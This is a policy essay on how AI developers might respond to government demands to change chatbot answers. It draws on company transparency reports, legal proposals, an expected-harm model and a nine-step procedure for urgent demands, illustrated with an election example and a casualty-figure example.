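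The company also has reasons to give in. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the goal of protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm", which an official can threaten to cause. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

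OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, all of them for user data. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and reports no orders from EU member states that year. But it counts only legally binding orders, so it would not include a phone call from a minister, even if OpenAI had changed an answer as a result.

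Anthropic received 22 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and provided data in nine cases, according to its *Government Requests Report*. The company promises to challenge vague or overly broad requests. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of Claude.ai and notes that the EU's template doesn't always suit such a service. The report includes web addresses that Anthropic has its search provider block, so a retrieval override could appear there, but a new sentence in the system prompt probably wouldn't.

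Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. It has no comparable figures for changes to Claude's answers.

Google's *Government requests to remove content* lists 40,239 requests in the first half of 2024, covering 604,741 items. National security was the most common specific reason, and Google notes that officials often target political content and criticism of the government. Maynard explains in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* that an item is a web address, video, account or other piece of content. Gemini's answers are hard to count this way because it rewrites them for every user.

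*Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* says that Google tries to narrow government demands and make sure the law authorises them. Google generally leaves courts to decide whether a statement is defamatory, and its *What is a content removal request?* lists informal letters from officials among the requests it may not follow. Google was much less cautious with its own models. It changed Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi after a minister's post, and withdrew Gemma from AI Studio after a senator's remark. Google may have seen both answers as faults in its own product, whereas web pages are other people's speech.

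Microsoft acted on 93% of the 3,170 removal requests that governments sent it in the second half of 2025, according to its *Government Requests for Content Removal Report*. South Korea raised the average. It sent 2,249 of the requests, and without them the rate falls to 79%. The report links the country's recent increase in requests to intimate images published without consent. Microsoft acted on 351 of 384 requests from China and none of the 14 from Russia. It may reject a request if officials can't show their legal authority or if the law conflicts with international standards. The report names Bing, OneDrive, Bing Ads and MSN as examples of the services it covers, but not the chatbot Copilot.

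Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* argues that generated answers generally fall outside the law's definition of content moderation, because users do not supply them and Bing does not host them. It still describes filters that withhold an answer, change the subject or send the user to an ordinary search. Microsoft measures how often these filters block too much, but the report doesn't include the results. Bing received 31 orders from EU authorities in the first half of 2026 and took a median of nine hours to resolve them, which would have been too slow to meet the deadline in example B.

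xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, accepts government requests only on official letterhead or in a form prescribed by law, and only with the signature of someone who can issue compulsory orders. SpaceXSI wrote these rules for user data and does not mention Grok's answers in them. The social network X counts the accounts and posts it removes or hides, according to X's *Information Requests*, so a public reply by Grok could appear in its figures but a private chat could not. xAI does publish Grok's system prompts. Readers can see from these that an instruction has changed, but not whether a government asked for it.

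### Proposals for false statements and crises

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, has principles for companies that face government demands for censorship. It asks members to interpret such demands narrowly and to look for ways to respect freedom of expression when local law conflicts with it.

Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* describes how the company applied GNI's guidelines in Vietnam. Vietnamese officials alleged that certain topics on Threads, Meta's social network, broke local law. Meta found no breach of its own rules but kept the topics out of the "Trending Now" list in Vietnam to keep the service available there. Users could still see the posts in their feeds and search for them. A chatbot could similarly stop volunteering a disputed fact but still give it when asked. That would be narrower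 than a refusal, but the company would still be hiding lawful information because a government had threatened its business.

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who exposed forged court orders, has proposed a system for false statements about individuals. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* calls it "notice-and-blocking". It would work as follows:

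1. A person tells the company that its chatbot has, for example, invented a criminal conviction and a newspaper quotation to support it.
2. An employee checks whether the quotation and the conviction exist.
3. If they don't, the company adds the claim to a list.
4. An output filter compares new answers with the list and removes the claim.

Volokh accepts that the filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless mentions of the person. He thinks the company should only have to take reasonable steps. If it ignored the complaint, it would be spreading a statement it knew was probably false, which can make a speaker liable under US defamation law. Volokh makes this argument tentatively in *Large Libel Models?*, an article on the same subject.

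He also makes an exception for a chatbot that accurately reports a credible source's allegation. If the subject disputes the allegation, the company shouldn't have to investigate who is right. In example B, the chatbot took the figure of 140 from news reports, so the developer would not have to block it. The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* has a similar exception, and would also require a complaint to identify the exact prompt and output. An exact prompt would help the election authority in example A, because the developer could reproduce the error before trying to fix it.

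Other proposals concern live events. CETaS, the British research centre that studied AI in crises, wants companies to show prominent warnings when users ask a chatbot about an unfolding event. It also wants the government to set severity thresholds for stepping in. Horton adds that the researchers see a role for chatbots in spreading accurate official information. A company can add a warning without deciding who is right, which would suit example B. But a voter in example A needs the correct time more than a reminder that chatbots make mistakes.

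Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, proposes a "crisis mode" for social media feeds, in which platforms would put official alerts above other results in the affected region and slow the spread of unverified posts. When tsunami alerts went out around the Pacific in July 2025, Grok wrongly told users that the authorities had cancelled them. Beaty wants the mode to have published limits and authorities to announce the end of an emergency as clearly as its beginning. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission is also preparing a protocol under the Act to help authorities coordinate during incidents and crises.

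A chatbot version would work well for tsunamis, because the agency that issues the alert also decides when it ends. In a war, the official source may be one of the warring parties. If the developer in example B automatically gave official statements priority, its chatbot would report 12 deaths even if nobody had sent a demand. A crisis mode therefore needs a list of subjects on which official sources take priority, such as evacuation routes and polling hours. The list should not include the conduct of a government's own army.

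### Four ways to respond

A company could **comply at once**. Officials may have intelligence about a planned riot that they can't share, and voters can remove a government but not a technology company. Delay could also cause harm that can't be undone, while a company can usually restore an answer. In example A, immediate compliance would give voters the right time, unless the letter was forged. In example B, it would let a government erase a report about its own air strike while the news was fresh, and it would reward the officials for setting a short deadline.

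A second policy is to **obey only binding orders**. A court can usually review an order, and the company avoids having to judge which governments deserve a favour. But applying the rule strictly in example A could leave the wrong closing time in place, because the election authority may have no power to order a correction. A company doesn't need an order to fix its own mistakes, so it makes more sense to require one only for suppression and withdrawal. In example B, the rule would protect the higher casualty figure if the government had no legal power to enforce its demand, but not if the law let a minister decide what was false, as Singapore's does.

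The company could also **act provisionally while reviewing** the demand. The EU's rules on terrorist content work this way, with removal first and a review within days. Perez illustrates a similar trade-off with an escalator's emergency stop button. Anyone may press it because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe, although Perez notes that an unnecessary stop can also injure people. A provisional change to a chatbot is reasonable under the same two conditions. Example A meets both once the developer has checked the time. In example B, the danger is uncertain, and users would lose the information when they most needed it. A provisional change there should add the government's figure and keep the other one.

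The strictest policy is to **refuse orders that breach human rights**, even if they are valid under local law. International human rights law allows governments to restrict speech only when the restriction is necessary and proportionate, and many national laws exceed that limit. Mchangama argues that people will get a growing share of the information they rely on through AI, so suppressing information in a chatbot could have a wider effect than removing one article. This policy would not prevent the correction in example A. In example B the developer would keep the figure of 140, but the government might then block the whole service or punish the developer's employees. The company would also decide for itself whether an order breaches human rights, and it could use the principle to resist rules that merely cost it money.

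No single policy works well for both examples, but a developer can combine several. It can correct verifiable errors without waiting for an order, require a binding order before it suppresses anything, make urgent changes provisional, and decide in advance which orders it will refuse.

### A simple model of acting before review

A small model shows when it makes sense to act first. It uses five quantities:

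- p is the probability that the demand is right.
- h is the hourly harm of the uncorrected answer.
- t is the number of hours that a review takes.
- c is the hourly harm of a wrongful change.
- d is the number of hours that a wrongful change lasts.

If the demand is right, acting before the review prevents t hours of harm, so the expected gain is p × h × t. If the demand is wrong, the change does harm until someone reverses it, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × c × d.

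Suppose the demand has a 90% chance of being right, both kinds of harm are 10 units an hour, and the review takes 23 hours. Complying before the review would avoid an expected 0.9 × 10 × 23 = 207 units of harm. The expected harm from complying depends on how long a mistake lasts.

| Duration of a wrongful change | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 207 | 24 | +183 |
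| 207 hours, or about 8.6 days | 207 | 207 | 0 |
| 1 year, or 8,760 hours | 207 | 8,760 | −8,553 |

An expiry date therefore matters more than a small improvement in the company's judgement. With a 24-hour limit, acting first is worthwhile if the demand has at least a 51% chance of being right. If mistakes last a year, that chance must be at least 99.7%.

Under the model, checking first is better when the check is quick. In example A, the developer can phone the election authority and read its website in about ten minutes. Suppose a wrong closing time does 50 units of harm an hour, and there is a 10% chance that the letter is forged. Skipping the check would prevent an expected 0.9 × 50 × 1/6 = 7.5 units of harm, because a genuine correction would go up ten minutes sooner. But if a forged letter would leave a false time up for eight hours, skipping the check would also add 0.1 × 50 × 8 =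 40 units of expected harm.

In example B, the type of change makes a large difference. Suppose the government has a 50% chance of being right, the review takes 23 hours and the change expires after 24. Removing the figure of 140 prevents an expected 0.5 × 10 × 23 = 115 units of harm and causes 0.5 × 10 × 24 = 120, so it does slightly more harm than good. Giving both figures might prevent only half as much harm, or 57.5 units. But wrongly adding a figure misleads people much less than wrongly removing one. If it does one unit of harm an hour, the expected harm is only 12 units.

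### What the model leaves out

The model omits the harm done when a fix changes answers it was not meant to touch, which occurs even when the demand is right. Let k be this harm per hour. If the demand is right, the company would make the change after the review anyway, so acting early adds t hours of this harm. If the demand is wrong, acting early adds d hours. The expected extra harm is k × [p × t + (1 − p) × d].

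With the first set of numbers and a 24-hour limit, the expression in brackets is 0.9 × 23 + 0.1 × 24 = 23.1. A precise fix with k = 1 reduces the gain of 183 units by about 23, to about 160. A broad filter with k = 8 reduces the gain by about 185, which eliminates it even though nine in ten demands are right.

The model also treats each demand as if it had no effect on later ones. If officials learn that a company acts first, they may send it more demands and prepare them less carefully. Suppose a company receives ten demands a week, nine of them right, and gains 1,830 units by acting first on all of them. Its reputation for speed then attracts 30 more demands, all unfounded:

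- **Gain from the 9 sound demands:** 9 × 10 × 23 = 2,070
- **Cost of the 31 unfounded ones:** 31 × 10 × 24 = 7,440
- **Net result:** 2,070 − 7,440 = −5,370

The company's policy and its 24-hour limit have not changed, but the policy now does more harm than good. The figures are invented, but the incentive is realistic. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh expects any liability for chatbots' output to bring many more claims, "sound or not". Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that people increasingly use AI to abuse takedown systems. AI could make plausible demands about chatbots just as easy to produce.

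Harm also rarely stays constant from hour to hour, as the closing time in example A shows. The model also assumes that the fix works, that the review reaches the right answer, and that a demand is either right or wrong. But a government can be right that an answer is false and still demand the wrong remedy.

Nobody knows p in advance. A company can estimate it from an authority's earlier demands, but only if it has recorded how they turned out. It should estimate p separately for each subject, because an authority may be reliable about polling hours but not about its critics.

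### A procedure for urgent demands

These results suggest a nine-step procedure. The company completes the first five steps before it changes anything, and can work on several of them at once.

1. **Authenticate the demand.** An employee calls the authority or court on a number that the company already has, because an official email address may have been hacked. The tone of a letter is no guide. Google has received four forged Indian court orders that threatened to punish it for disobeying.
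2. **Find the legal basis.** The company asks which law applies, what it requires and where, and why the matter can't wait. If officials have no power to compel the change, the company treats their message as a report of a possible error.
3. **Check the facts.** Someone compares the answer with the best available source and records whether the demand is right, wrong or disputed. An authority's own records can settle its polling hours, but not an accusation against it.
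4. **Choose the narrowest reversible change.** Adding a fact or naming a source comes first, then blocking a particular claim, then refusing a subject, and withdrawal comes last. The company saves the old settings and tests the fix on rewordings, neighbouring facts and other languages.
5. **Limit the change by place and time.** It applies only where the authority has jurisdiction and has an expiry date from the start. For breaking news, 24 hours is a sensible default.
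6. **Tell users.** A notice beside the affected answers says what has changed and who asked for it.
7. **Log and publish the demand.** The record includes informal requests, the times of each step, the old and new instructions, and the test results.
8. **Review the decision.** A person who did not make the first decision examines it again before the expiry date, and hears from anyone whose information the company has suppressed.
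9. **Let the change expire or renew it.** A renewal needs fresh reasons and a new expiry date. The company also retests the change whenever it updates the model.

Companies already follow parts of this procedure for other content. X's *TERREG Report 2025* says that X hides terrorist content only within the EU, and only after a valid and properly scoped order. Meta's *Content restrictions* says that Meta usually tells users which state authority asked for a restriction, though not in seven places, including Brazil, Hong Kong and India. Google shares details of removal requests with the Lumen database, including the date, the country and any court order that isn't confidential. A chatbot developer's record would need examples of questions and answers from before and after the change instead of a web address.

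In example A, suppose the authority's letter arrives at 9 a.m. By 9:15 an employee has phoned the authority and found the correct closing time on its website. The operator adds a dated sentence to the system prompt and sets its software to fetch the official page when users ask about voting. Testers ask about the closing time in several wordings and languages, and about the neighbouring city whose polls close at nine. The correction could reach voters by 10 a.m., two hours before the deadline, and expire at midnight. Users would see a short note about the chatbot's earlier error, which would help anyone who had already read the wrong time.

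Example B takes longer. The developer confirms that the demand is genuine and asks for its legal basis and any evidence for the lower number. Meanwhile, an employee checks that the chatbot reports the journalists' findings accurately and that no news organisation has withdrawn its story. Within the six hours, the developer can have the chatbot give both figures, name their sources and state that the count is disputed. The developer tells the government that it won't remove the figure of 140 without a binding order.

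If the government then issues such an order, the developer should ask a court to suspend it. If no court will act in time, the developer has to choose between hiding the figure in that country and refusing. Hiding it keeps the rest of the chatbot available there, and is easier to defend if a notice tells users that something is missing, because they can look for it elsewhere. The developer should refuse to have the chatbot state as fact that 12 people died, because that would deceive users on the government's behalf. It should also refuse to hide the figure from people in other countries.

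### Objections to the procedure

**Small firms can't do all this.** A start-up may have no lawyer on call and no staff on duty when an order arrives. But a firm that receives two demands a year needs only an emergency contact, a list of official phone numbers and a setting that makes every urgent change expire. It can also reject vague demands with little work. Automattic's *Government Takedown Demands* says the company can't process requests that are too broad or fail to identify the content. Firms that build on another company's model could ask that company to share its tests and legal advice. A small firm would still find a one-hour deadline harder to meet than a large one would, which is a good reason for legislators to give it more time.

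**Some orders are secret.** A court can forbid a company to reveal an order, and Google has a category for "suppression orders" whose existence it may not be allowed to disclose. A company can still keep an internal record to publish when the secrecy ends, and it can ask for permission to publish a total. Anthropic reports US national security requests for user data after a one-year delay and only as a range, which was 0–99 for 2024. Such a wide range would be of little use for reporting orders to change model outputs, since a single order could affect millions of people. If the law forbids even a general notice to users, the company should count that as a reason to challenge the order or refuse it.

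**Refusal can put employees in danger.** A government may threaten to arrest a company's local staff, and it would be wrong to expect them to go to prison over a model's answer. A company can reduce the risk by making these decisions in another country and giving local employees no power to change the model, so that threatening them achieves less. Before it opens an office, it should decide whether it can protect the staff there. These steps don't remove the danger completely. If the company gives in to protect someone, it should limit the change to that country, set an expiry date and record the real reason, so that it can restore the original answer once the person is safe.
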